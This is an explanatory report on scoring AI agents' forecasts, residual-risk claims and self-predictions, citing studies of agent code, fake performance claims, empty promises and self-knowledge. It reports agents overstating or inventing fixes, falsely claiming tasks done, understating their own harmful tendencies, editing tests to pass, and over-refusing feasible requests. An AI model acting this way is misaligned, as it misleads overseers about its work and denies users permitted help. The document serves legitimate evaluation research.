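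Later commits overwrite code often enough to affect how long a fix can be followed. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) reports on code that agents and people added to 215 open-source projects. By the end of 2025, at least five months after each merge, later commits had changed or deleted 28.0% of the agents' lines and 34.5% of the human lines, with each pull request counted equally. Some of these edits only rename a variable and would not end the follow-up of a fix.

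Follow-up also ends when the study does, so *Who Finishes the Job?* left out pull requests merged less than 30 days before its data ended. Dropping them is much safer than dropping overwritten fixes, because the merge date doesn't depend on whether the change later failed. But it can leave very little data on a new product. Only 63 of Claude Code's 130 pull requests remained.

### What happens to merged changes

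Data on merged code can give a rough base rate for claims that a fix will hold. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) looked for reverts within 90 days of a merge, and *Who Finishes the Job?* looked for repairs within 30 days. Both papers cover all kinds of merged changes, including new features.

| Author of the change | Reverted within 90 days | Repaired within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% | 5.5% |
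| Devin | 14.5% | 3.7% |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% | 3.5% |
| Cursor | 11.4% | 5.2% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% | 3.2% |
| People | 11.5% | 2.3% (earlier merges only) |

Codex has the lowest revert rate and the highest repair rate, so a team that looked at only one column could draw the wrong conclusion. The revert rates are also less reliable than the repair rates. Kraishan counted a change as reverted if a later commit touched its most-edited file and had a message that looked like a revert. In a busy file, that commit might have removed somebody else's work. Such miscounts may be why the revert rate for people is five times the repair rate, although the longer period will explain some of the gap.

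Kraishan's comparison of agents with people also uses pull requests from different sets of projects. The human pull requests came from 810 projects, and only 9,750 of the agents' pull requests came from those same projects. The revert rate for Codex alone is based on 17,756 pull requests, so at least 8,000 of them came from other projects, where reverts may be rarer regardless of who writes the code.

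*Who Finishes the Job?* made a fairer comparison by using the same projects and period for both groups. It confirmed a repair for 3.68% of agents' merges and 2.34% of humans' merges. Within projects, the odds of a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). Half of the repairs came within the first week. These rates are probably too low, because the search missed repairs that came after 30 days, edited only other files, or weren't labeled as fixes.

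Several studies measure how long agents' lines of code survive unchanged, which is an even less direct measure of whether a fix holds. A developer may edit a sound fix to add a feature, and a broken fix may stay unchanged for years. The results also depend on the method. Rahman and colleagues compared people's code across projects with code by Devin, an agent that works largely unsupervised, and ran 22 versions of the comparison. When they treated every line as independent, 15 versions showed that developers changed Devin's code sooner, but only three did once the analysis allowed for lines from the same project changing together.

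Inferring the reason for a change from its commit message can also lead to errors. In the earlier study that Rahman and colleagues re-examined, a search for "auth" was meant to find security work, but it also matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to their commits. This raised the share of agents' code changes classed as preventive to 29.7%, compared with 18.8% for human code.

People's fixes often fail too. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), Yin, Yuan and colleagues studied incorrect fixes in Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system. According to *An Exploratory Study on Regression Vulnerabilities* (2022), Yin and colleagues found that at least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes for bugs discovered after release were incorrect and affected users. Developers who had never worked on the files before wrote 27% of the incorrect fixes. We can't conclude that agents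 do better from their 4.5% repair rate, because that rate covers just 30 days and the 2011 study covered only fixes for operating system bugs, which are harder than the average change.

### Fixes that never worked

A fix that never worked can look durable if nobody complains. This is a particular risk with performance fixes, because users who are used to a slow page may not report that it is still slow.

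*Merged, Not Measured* tested this by rerunning agents' performance fixes. The researchers drew 30 fixes that maintainers had rejected and whose pull requests reported a measurement, and got 23 to run. They ran the same workload three times on the code before and after each fix. A claim counted as reproduced if the improvement was at least half what the agent had claimed or, when the agent had given no number, if the code ran at least 1.2 times as fast.

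| Result for the 23 rejected fixes | Fixes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced | 6 | 26% |
| Partly reproduced | 4 | 17% |
| Not reproduced | 13 | 57% |

The agent claimed that one fix made a function two to seven times faster, but the function took two and a half times as long on 1,000 inputs. For another fix, the change the agent described wasn't in the code.

Because maintainers had rejected all 23 fixes, these figures don't measure how often agents' performance claims are true in general. They also don't show that maintainers rejected the fixes for being slow, since maintainers gave no reason for most of the performance fixes they rejected in the study. The test was a pilot, and for 16 of the fixes, the agent that ran it had to construct a workload, which may have missed the situation in which the fix helps.

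The researchers also tested 30 merged fixes, running each version 12 times at each of three workload sizes. Eighteen improved performance as much as the agent had claimed, three improved it by less, and nine brought no significant gain or made the code slower. We can't compare these results with those for the rejected fixes, because this sample favoured fixes that were easy to run and the rules were stricter. Fourteen of the merged fixes also changed what the program did on inputs that the existing tests didn't cover. Some of those changes may be harmless, but any of them could mean that the fix broke something else.

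Both experiments compared old versions of the code, so they test whether the fixes worked when delivered rather than whether they lasted. A scorer measuring durability should run the same check first. Otherwise, a fix that did nothing will count as a success if nobody complains for 90 days.

### Fixes to a model's behaviour

Developers also try to fix faults in language models, for example by training a model to stop agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs (sycophancy). In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten such faults, including sycophancy and deception. For each fault, the agents tried to improve a small model's scores on three to five benchmarks without seeing the test questions.

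Chen and colleagues tested whether the original fault returned in new situations by using another benchmark, which they had withheld from the agents. Models treated with the agents' top-ranked method did better on it than the untreated model for all ten faults. The researchers then ran Petri, an automated tool designed to provoke bad behaviour, in conversations of one, three and five turns. The treated models did better in almost every combination of fault and conversation length. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to new cases.

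The Petri results are the least biased evidence because Chen and colleagues didn't use them to choose anything. They used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test with Petri and on larger models, so the chosen method's score on that benchmark may be partly luck.

To find out whether a fix broke something else, the researchers tested general knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following. They rejected a method if the 95% interval for any of these scores lay entirely below the original model's score. This check could miss a small loss, or damage to an ability they didn't test, such as programming.

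They didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Such training is the closest equivalent to a later commit undoing a fix. A model that isn't retrained will respond to the same prompts next year much as it does today, so predicting how many days a fix will last means little unless the model's users or tools change. A better claim would be "after the next round of training, the model will agree with the user's mistake in at most 5% of these 1,000 test conversations". The claim needs a rate because these fixes rarely remove a fault completely. In one run on sycophancy, the agents' best method closed only about 29% of the gap between the original model's scores and perfect ones.

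### Scoring an agent's own forecasts

None of these studies scored an agent's own forecast of how long its fix would hold. The closest is Rahman and Shihab's *Will It Survive?* (2026), in which a separate program used a file's size and recent changes to predict whether developers would later modify an agent's code, with an AUROC of 0.78. But developers may modify code even when nothing is wrong with it.

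A team could collect the missing forecasts by asking the agent, at each merge, for the chance that the fix will hold for 30 days and for 90 days. To account for overwritten fixes when scoring these forecasts, it could give more weight to the fixes it could still follow. In the example of 100 fixes, 90 survived the first month but the team could follow only 50 of them further, so each of the 50 counts as 1.8 fixes. The 40 that held then count as 72, and the ten that failed late count as 18. Adding the ten early failures brings the total to 100, so 72% held, the same as the Kaplan–Meier estimate. The same weights work for a Brier score. Like Kaplan–Meier, they give biased results if the team overwrites weak fixes sooner than strong ones.

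The agent's forecasts should have to beat simple predictors available at the merge. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, a pull request with ten times as many commits as another in the same project had about six times the odds of needing a repair. An agent that knows how hard a fix was should be able to predict repairs at least as well as a count of commits does.

Testing an agent's forecasts of whether its fixes will hold would take many fixes. If 4.5% of fixes need a repair within 30 days, a hundred forecasts will include only four or five failures. An agent that always gave a fix a 95.5% chance of holding would have an expected Brier score of 0.043, while one that always claimed 99% would score 0.044, even though it put the risk of a repair at less than a quarter of its true level. The logarithmic score separates them better, at 0.18 and 0.22, but a team would still need about 450 fixes to see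 20 failures.

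## Testing claims that the remaining risk is small

A claim that little risk remains implies that failures will be rare, so the evidence for it is mostly a lack of failures. Such a claim can be badly wrong and still look right for a long time.

### The parts of a risk claim

To test the claim that "the residual risk is low", someone first has to specify an event, a unit of exposure, a severity and a number. The unit of exposure is whatever gives the event a chance to happen, such as an order, an hour of operation or a month in use.

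In the online shop's log, the agent gave a 10% chance of at least one oversold item in 30 days. If the shop takes 50,000 orders in that time, this is a chance of about two in a million per order. Both figures describe the same risk, but most readers would call only the smaller one low.

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) suggest measuring reliability in failures per hour for a system that constantly controls something dangerous, and in failures per demand for one that acts only in an emergency, such as a reactor's shutdown system. They also show that civil aviation's usual limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours still leaves a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

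A broader definition of failure, which counts less severe problems, gives a higher estimate of the remaining risk. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates incidents in use by multiplying a model's failure rate per response by the expected number of queries. Counting responses such as gibberish as failures also changed the ratios between the models' failure rates, so a claim that one model is "ten times safer" depends on which failures are counted.

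### A developer's risk rating

AI developers also publish statements about risk, but these aren't self-reports by a model. In its pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic (2025) considered whether its model Claude Opus 4 might act on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It rated this risk "very low, but not completely negligible". People wrote the report, using capability tests, audits of the model's behaviour, monitoring data and experience with earlier models. An internal team and METR then reviewed it, whereas an agent's closing remark about a fix usually gets no such review. Both reviewers endorsed the rating but doubted some of the arguments and evidence.

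The rating includes an event and a severity but no probability. Anthropic says it didn't understand the possible routes to harm well enough to agree on a precise one. In their summary of the work, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explain that they chose the term "risk report" because they weren't claiming to have reached a specific level of risk set in advance.

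We can hardly test a rating of "very low" risk against outcomes, because a year without a catastrophe is likely whether the risk is one in a hundred or one in a million. Some of the rating's premises are easier to test, such as the premise that Opus 4 is unreliable at complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work. If benchmarks showed otherwise, the case for the rating would be weaker. But even if every premise held, someone would still have to judge whether together they make the risk "very low".

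### How many clean trials a small risk needs

Suppose each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest risk that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, we can set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

If *n* independent trials produce no failure, the 95% upper bound on the risk is about 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three, and it relies on ln(1 − *p*) being close to −*p* when the risk *p* is small. A hundred trials without a failure support only the claim that the risk is below 3%. Showing that it is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000.

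The 95% means that if the risk were above the bound, a record this clean would occur less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the risk is below the bound.

A true claim can easily fail this test. If the real risk is one in 2,000, there is only a 22% chance that 3,000 trials will all succeed. A few failures don't refute a claim that the risk is below one in a thousand, because a system with exactly that risk would fail three times on average. Seven or more failures would be strong evidence against the claim, and one to six would leave it unsettled.

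The trials also have to resemble real use, with orders like the ones customers place, in roughly the same proportions. Running the same order through the shop's software 3,000 times tests little more than that one order, unless the fault depends on timing. Each result also needs a reliable check. If the check misses half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.

Independence between runs is harder to guarantee. Salako and Zhao's *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic, because when runs are dependent, software with an unacceptably high failure rate can still be very likely to pass a long test. For example, if the first run leaves data in memory that later runs reuse, the other 2,999 may never execute the faulty step.

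If a run fails and the agent repairs the fault, the tester might want to restart the count from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites work by Littlewood and Wright showing that it is more conservative to keep the failure in the record and assume the repair changed nothing. With one failure in *n* runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.7/*n*, so supporting a claim of "below one in a thousand" takes about 4,740 runs in total. If the failure came on run 500, the tester needs 4,240 more runs, compared with 3,000 after a restart. Under this simple bound, restarting is stricter if the failure came after about run 1,750.

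### Scoring very small probabilities

As with the forecasts of repairs, the Brier score barely changes when small probabilities are wrong. Suppose an agent gives each of its fixes a 0.1% chance of causing an outage, and the true chance is 1%. An accurate forecast of 1% would have an expected score of 0.0099. The agent's error adds (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081, so understating the risk tenfold makes the score less than 1% worse. The expected logarithmic score would rise from 0.056 to 0.070, about 25%.

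Both scores penalise overstating a risk more than understating it by the same factor.

| Stated risk, when the truth is 1% | Added Brier loss | Added logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.014 |
| 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.0081 | 0.071 |

This doesn't encourage an agent to misstate its beliefs, because both scores are proper. But it can rank a complacent agent above a cautious one, which is the wrong order if an outage is much worse than an unnecessary check.

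Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a proper score that has an adjustable penalty for underestimates and stays finite even when the stated risk is zero. They used it to compare methods of estimating how often small language models produce a particular word, with probabilities from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. A method that tended to overestimate did best when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, but generally lost to other methods when both errors were penalized about equally. Their comparison relies on knowing the true probabilities, whereas somebody scoring an agent's fixes knows only which ones failed.

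Under any scoring rule, rare failures provide most of the information. A failure is ten times as likely if the risk is 1% as it is if the risk is 0.1%, and it takes about 250 successes to cancel out that evidence. Pooling many claims and comparing expected with observed failures is therefore more informative. The expected number is the sum of the stated probabilities, so 1,000 fixes at 0.1% each should produce about one failure. The chance of five or more failures is only about 0.4% if the agent is right, but 97% if the true risk is 1%. A hundred fixes would be far too few, because even at a true risk of 1%, there is a 37% chance that none would fail.

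The scorer should also compare the totals for each type of work, since errors in opposite directions can cancel in the overall total. It should treat failures that share a cause as weaker evidence than failures with separate causes.

### Estimating the defects nobody found

An agent that reviews code may report that no further defects remain. Capture–recapture, a method from ecology, estimates how many a review has missed from the overlap between two reviewers. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 defects and another finds 15, with 10 in common. The second reviewer found half of the first one's defects. If it also found half of all the defects, there are 30 in total:

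estimated total = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30.

Together the reviewers found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different defects, which leaves an estimated five unfound.

This estimate is rough. If the reviewers had found eight defects in common, the estimate would be 10 or 11 unfound defects, and if they had found 12 in common, it would be two. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) reports that software inspections need at least four reviewers for suitable results. The code also has to stay the same between reviews. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a version in which one team finds security flaws and leaves them unfixed to see whether another team finds them too. It notes that the estimate may have little value if developers are changing the code quickly.

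The method assumes that the second reviewer is no more likely to find a defect the first reviewer found than one the first reviewer missed. Reviewers built on similar models probably violate this assumption, because they tend to notice and miss the same things. Suppose the code has 60 defects, and both models can recognise the same 30 but none of the others. If the reviewers find 20 and 15 of the recognisable defects, with 10 in common, the estimated total is still 30. Since they have found 25 different defects, the estimate implies that five remain, when 35 actually do.

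In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), language models typically found only three or four of the nine vulnerabilities in a file. If two models found the same four and no others, capture–recapture would suggest that none remained, even though five did.

Programs written by separate teams have a similar problem. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if they failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for everyone, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too.

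A team can reduce the problem by pairing a model with a person or a different kind of tool, and can use planted defects to check what each reviewer misses. But if one reviewer looks only for security flaws and the other only for slow code, they will find few of the same defects and the estimate will be too high.

Ten faults in an obscure menu may matter less to users than one on the sign-in page, so counting defects doesn't measure the risk to users. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) estimates the chance that the next user will meet a new defect by dividing the number of defects seen exactly once by the number of observations. Suppose 1,000 people try a program, none of them meets more than one defect, and six defects affect exactly one person each. The estimate is 6/1,000, or 0.6%. The 1,000 has to include people who met no defect, because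 dividing by the number of defect reports would instead estimate the share of future reports that concern a new defect.

The estimate that Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call an upper bound is one only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 observations, it was at or above the true value in 53% of samples.

### What testing alone can't establish

Testing becomes impractical when the acceptable risk is very small. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in a ten-hour flight. On average it would run for ten billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for one failure.

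Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion from Bayesian statistics. Someone who starts with no other evidence and sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only an even chance of running another 1,000. The program would need a billion hours of testing without failure before that person could give it an even chance of running a billion more.

Repairing faults during the test doesn't solve this, because the faults that cause failures most often show up first and each later repair removes less risk. In one command and control system, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70.

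Butler and Finelli point out that when a system runs several versions and takes a vote, testers can't assume that the versions fail independently. If three versions did fail independently, each once in a million runs, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion. Without that assumption, testers have to measure the joint failures, and measuring such rare events would take as long as testing the whole system directly.

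The main reply is to use other evidence as well, just as a team that knows how often its repairs work can learn more from three months without a crash. If half of a team's repairs are complete and the rest still fail in 1% of runs, 300 clean runs make it about 95% likely that a new repair is complete, while the rule of three would support only the claim that its failure rate is below 1%. But if the incomplete repairs fail in only 0.1% of runs, the chance that the new one is complete is just 57%.

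Littlewood and Strigini accept this kind of reasoning but doubt that prior evidence is usually strong enough. If a development method has succeeded in all ten of its previous uses, and we know nothing else, they would put the chance of another success at 11/12, or about 92%. That is useful, but far from enough to support a claim that the failure rate is one in a billion.

Others put more weight on what testing can do. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every one, and that merely following a standard may lead them to miss opportunities to reduce risk. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny having set a fixed limit for all software. They say that faster computers allow far more testing,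 but that doubt about whether the test correctly recognises failures then matters more.

They recommend stating a confidence along with the risk, such as "90% confident that fewer than one run in a thousand will fail". This form also suits agents. If a scorer can later measure the failure rate for many claims made with 90% confidence, the rate should be below the stated limit for about nine in ten of them.

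A structured argument, often called a safety case, lists the evidence for a claim and the assumptions that connect the evidence to the claim. Anthropic's report is similar in form. Unlike a bare claim of "low risk", a structured argument lets a reviewer challenge a particular assumption. But a clear argument doesn't make up for weak evidence, and it may not produce a number that anyone can score.

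### From a small test to large-scale use

A language model can respond differently to the same prompt, which gives testers another source of evidence. A prompt that got a safe answer may still have a one-in-10,000 chance of getting a harmful one, so testers can learn from near misses as well as failures.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to forecast risks at a larger scale. They estimate each query's elicitation probability, *p*, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln *p*). For the riskiest queries, which have the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score tends to fall in a straight line as the score rises. So they fit a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it.

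Suppose the worst query in a hundred has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst in a thousand has a one-in-10,000 chance. The line predicts a chance of about 0.2% for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000. If a tester instead sampled one response to each of 1,000 queries and saw no failures, they could use the rule of three to exclude only failure rates above 0.3%, or about 300 failures in 100,000 queries.

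The researchers tested the method on older Claude models, using requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful response to each query. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

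The average forecast error across all settings was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the same forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Jones and colleagues also assumed that future queries would resemble the test queries, which would not hold if people adapted their requests to get around a model's safeguards. They extrapolated to at most 1,000 times as many queries as they tested, and a model that handles billions of queries would need a much longer extrapolation.

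Later work estimates the individual probabilities from fewer responses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful responses more often. They then weight each response by how likely the original model was to produce it, relative to the altered one. This can estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 responses, whereas 500 responses from the original model would probably include no failures. The method needs access to the model's internals, so an outside customer usually couldn't use it on a commercial model.

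They also show that a single response can understate the risk. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each one once, always choosing the most likely next word. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Harmless rewordings could change the risk by several orders of magnitude, so a claim about one prompt may not hold for similar prompts.

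These methods could help settle a claim about a model's behaviour, such as "at most one response in 10,000 will be harmful". They are harder to apply to an ordinary software fix, because a deterministic program either fails on an input or doesn't, and a pass doesn't show how close the program came to failing.

### Individually, in bulk or not at all

| Risk claim | How to score it | What it takes |
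|---|---|---|
| "Fewer than one stress-test run in 1,000 will oversell" | Individually | At least 3,000 independent runs |
| "This file has no further defects" | Individually, but usually only if it is false | One confirmed defect |
| "This fix has a 0.1% chance of causing an outage this month" | Only in bulk | About 1,000 similar claims to tell 0.1% from 1% |
| "This system will fail less than once in a billion hours" | Not in practice before large-scale use | More testing time than anyone has |
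| "The remaining risk is low" | Not at all as worded | An event, a unit of exposure, a severity and a number |

A claim about a rate is the easiest to score because thousands of trials can test it. A claim about what one fix will do this month gets only one outcome, so a team that makes 20 fixes a month would need about four years to collect 1,000 outcomes. The team would learn sooner by also asking the agent for the chance of a more common problem, such as an outage that the backup system catches. If the agent's estimate is 2% but the problem follows 10% of fixes, the team has good reason to doubt the agent's estimate of 0.1% for full outages. Accurate forecasts of the common problem wouldn't prove that the 0.1% is right, though.

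## Testing promises and predictions about the model's own conduct

An agent can describe its future behaviour with a promise, such as "I'll remind you tomorrow", or a prediction, such as "I would never edit the tests to make them pass".

### Promises an agent has no means to keep

Tang and colleagues call a promise feasible if the agent's tools and runtime (the software that decides when the model runs) could carry out the action at the promised time. Promises that aren't feasible are empty commitments. Examples are a promised reminder from a chatbot with no scheduler, "I'll email you the summary" from one without an email tool, and "a colleague will call you back" from one that can't pass requests to a person.

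An agent with a scheduler can say "I'll remind you at 9 am" without scheduling the reminder. Some agents even say "Done! Reminder set for 9 am" when no tool call has set one.

To test how often models make these mistakes, Tang and colleagues sent 293 requests, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning," to four small open-weight models (which anyone can download) and to OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Some setups included a scheduler, and some included a short description of the runtime.

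| Share of replies that failed | Four open-weight models | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| No tools, runtime not described | 45.9% | 4.4% |
| No tools, runtime described | 25.0% | 1.7% |
| Scheduler available, runtime not described | 14.8% | 3% |

The 45.9% consists of 37.2% with an empty promise and 8.7% with a false claim of completion. GPT-6.1 Sol made no false claims of completion in any setup. Without tools, it usually said that it couldn't do what the user asked or explained how the user could do it.

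GPT-6.1 Sol also judged the replies, including its own, and the human labels used to check its verdicts covered only the open-weight models. If we discount false alarms at the rate those labels suggest, the open-weight models still failed at least 31.5% of the time. The difference between them and GPT-6.1 Sol is therefore probably real, but the 4.4% figure is less certain.

These rates apply only when a user asks for something to happen later. In chat logs from 2023 and 2024, the checker flagged fewer than three empty promises per 1,000 replies by assistants without tools, and human reviewers confirmed only seven of the 49 they checked. The rates also depend on the mix of requests. Across both roles, general assistant and support agent, the open-weight models failed on 51.7% of requests written from templates but only 26.2% of those adapted from real voice commands.

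### Why refusals belong beside the failures

A model could avoid all these failures by refusing every request. Tang and colleagues therefore also report over-refusal, the share of feasible requests that the agent declines. Without tools, Qwen3.5 9B failed less often than Llama 3.1 8B (35.5% against 50.2%). But when both had a scheduler, Qwen declined 15% of feasible requests, while Llama declined 0.5%.

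Over-refusal also changes which remedy looks best. Tang and colleagues tried three on the open-weight models.

| Change in percentage points | Failures, no tools | Failures, with scheduler | Over-refusal, with scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the runtime | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Instruct the model to call a tool or say no | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check each reply and rewrite those that fail | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

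When the agent has a scheduler, the instruction leads to about 13 fewer failures over the 293 requests, but also about 17 more refusals of requests the agent could have carried out. Rewriting does better on both measures, but it only replaces a false promise with an honest reply and doesn't set any reminders.

Tang and colleagues count a promise as backed if the agent calls a suitable tool, even if it enters the wrong day. Finding out whether an agent keeps a feasible promise requires a later check. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) checked 525 promises to send money or products in a simulated market, using the simulator's records to see whether each transfer happened within a period fixed in advance. The agents kept 31.5% of the promises in emails labelled neutral, 56.9% of those in emails labelled misaligned, and about a third overall. The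 count includes offers, so some transfers may have failed because the other side declined, which a scorer could make a void condition.

### Asking models how they would behave

The statement "I would not use a forbidden tool" is a prediction rather than a promise, and its accuracy depends on how well the model can describe its own tendencies. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested this ability with nine behavioural evaluations, including tests of demographic bias, lying under pressure, cheating for points and breaking company policy. The twelve model entries were six small and mid-sized models, along with Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which were each entered twice, once with reasoning on and once with it off.

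Blandfort and Pawar split each evaluation into conditions and measured how often the model showed the behaviour in each one. In the sycophancy test, for example, a model answered exam questions and the user then insisted that a different answer was right. Each exam subject was a condition, and the rate was how often the model abandoned a correct answer. They asked the model to predict its rates and calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions rose and fell exactly in step with the behaviour, and 0 would mean no relationship. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would not give in on any subject. Blandfort and Pawar scored such constant predictions as zero because they don't show where the behaviour is more likely.

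| Source of the prediction | Information given | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | A description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | A description of the situation | +0.16 |
| The model, about itself | Its measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 |
| Another model, Claude Sonnet 4 | The same measured rates | +0.28 |
| The model, about itself | The exact test items | +0.24 |
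| The model, about AI agents in general | The exact test items | +0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves | The exact test items | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | No question to any model | +0.53 |

Models predicted their own behaviour more accurately when they saw the exact test items, but asking them about "capable AI agents in general" worked just as well (+0.24 and +0.28, a difference small enough to be due to chance). Their answers also correlated almost as well with other models' behaviour (+0.25) as with their own (+0.27). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models were mostly describing how AI assistants behave in general.

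The larger models weren't detectably better at this. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, their direct self-reports scored 0.02 higher than those of the smaller models, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement is still possible.

Asking about "you" consistently made the answers more flattering. In the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description predicted a rate for themselves 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general. With the exact items, the gap was 9 points. In the evaluation that tests whether agents use a forbidden tool under pressure, direct self-reports were on average 42 points too low. For exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, asking about "you" raised the predictions. Blandfort and Pawar added the comparison between "you" and AI agents in general after seeing the test results, so it needs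 repeating. But they had predicted before the test that self-reports would understate harmful behaviour, and the results confirmed this.

### What a self-prediction has to beat

A model can predict its behaviour correctly without knowing anything specific about itself. We could test an agent's prediction by asking how often it would edit a project's tests instead of fixing the code, then measuring how often it does.

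| Situation | Measured | "You" | "AI agents in general" | Other models, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy bug | 2% | 0% | 5% | 3% |
| Tight deadline | 10% | 0% | 15% | 12% |
| Bug that the agent can't fix | 40% | 5% | 30% | 35% |
| Correlation with the measured rates | | 0.98 | 0.98 | More than 0.99 |
| Average error | | 16 points | 6 points | 3 points |

The agent's self-prediction has a correlation of 0.98, but this doesn't show self-knowledge. The generic answer does just as well, because any AI agent is more likely to cheat when it can't fix the bug. The self-prediction also understates the risk in the most serious case by 35 points.

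A self-prediction is evidence of self-knowledge only if it beats both the model's answer to the same question about AI agents in general and a prediction by an outsider, such as another model, with the same information. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, self-predictions beat neither, and Claude Sonnet 4 made better use of a model's past rates than the model itself did.

Other models' measured behaviour is a harder control to interpret, because it includes test results that the model being tested has never seen. A model could know something unique about itself and still predict its own behaviour less accurately than those results do. Blandfort and Pawar therefore checked whether self-predictions added any predictive information to other models' results. Direct self-reports added nothing detectable. Predictions made when the model was given the exact test items added a little (partial correlation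 +0.12), but this might reflect a better reading of the items rather than self-knowledge.

A test of self-knowledge also needs models that behave differently from one another. The models mostly found the same exam subjects difficult, and only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation in their accuracy was specific to each model, so failing to beat the generic answer there is weak evidence about self-knowledge. In the policy evaluations, as much as 97% of the variation was specific to the model, yet direct self-reports had a correlation of only +0.01 with policy violations.

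A team that can't test a model directly may learn more by testing a similar model than by asking the model about itself. If the team can only ask the model questions, asking about AI agents in general should produce a less flattering answer that is at least as accurate as the model's answer about itself.

### Models that predict their next answer

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, got a more favourable result with a different kind of prediction. They asked a model to predict a detail of its answer to a prompt, such as the answer's second letter or whether the model would choose the option that brings in more money. They then ran the prompt separately to check the prediction.

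Without training, the models predicted their own answers about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. For comparison, they trained other models on the same number of examples of that model's behaviour. On new kinds of task, Llama 70B predicted its own answers correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's answers 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own answers 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's answers 36.6% of the time. General ability can't explain the result, since each model predicted itself better than the other model did. More examples didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

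The models couldn't predict details that depend on a long answer, such as the name of the main character in a story. The training also didn't consistently help on other tests of self-knowledge.

The two studies are compatible because they tested different abilities. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict one short answer to one prompt, while Blandfort and Pawar mostly asked untrained models how often they would do something across many situations. Blandfort and Pawar also repeated the single-answer training and measured both abilities.

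| Model | Correct predictions of single answers, before and after | Correlation of self-reported rates, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | +0.18 → +0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | +0.13 → +0.20 |
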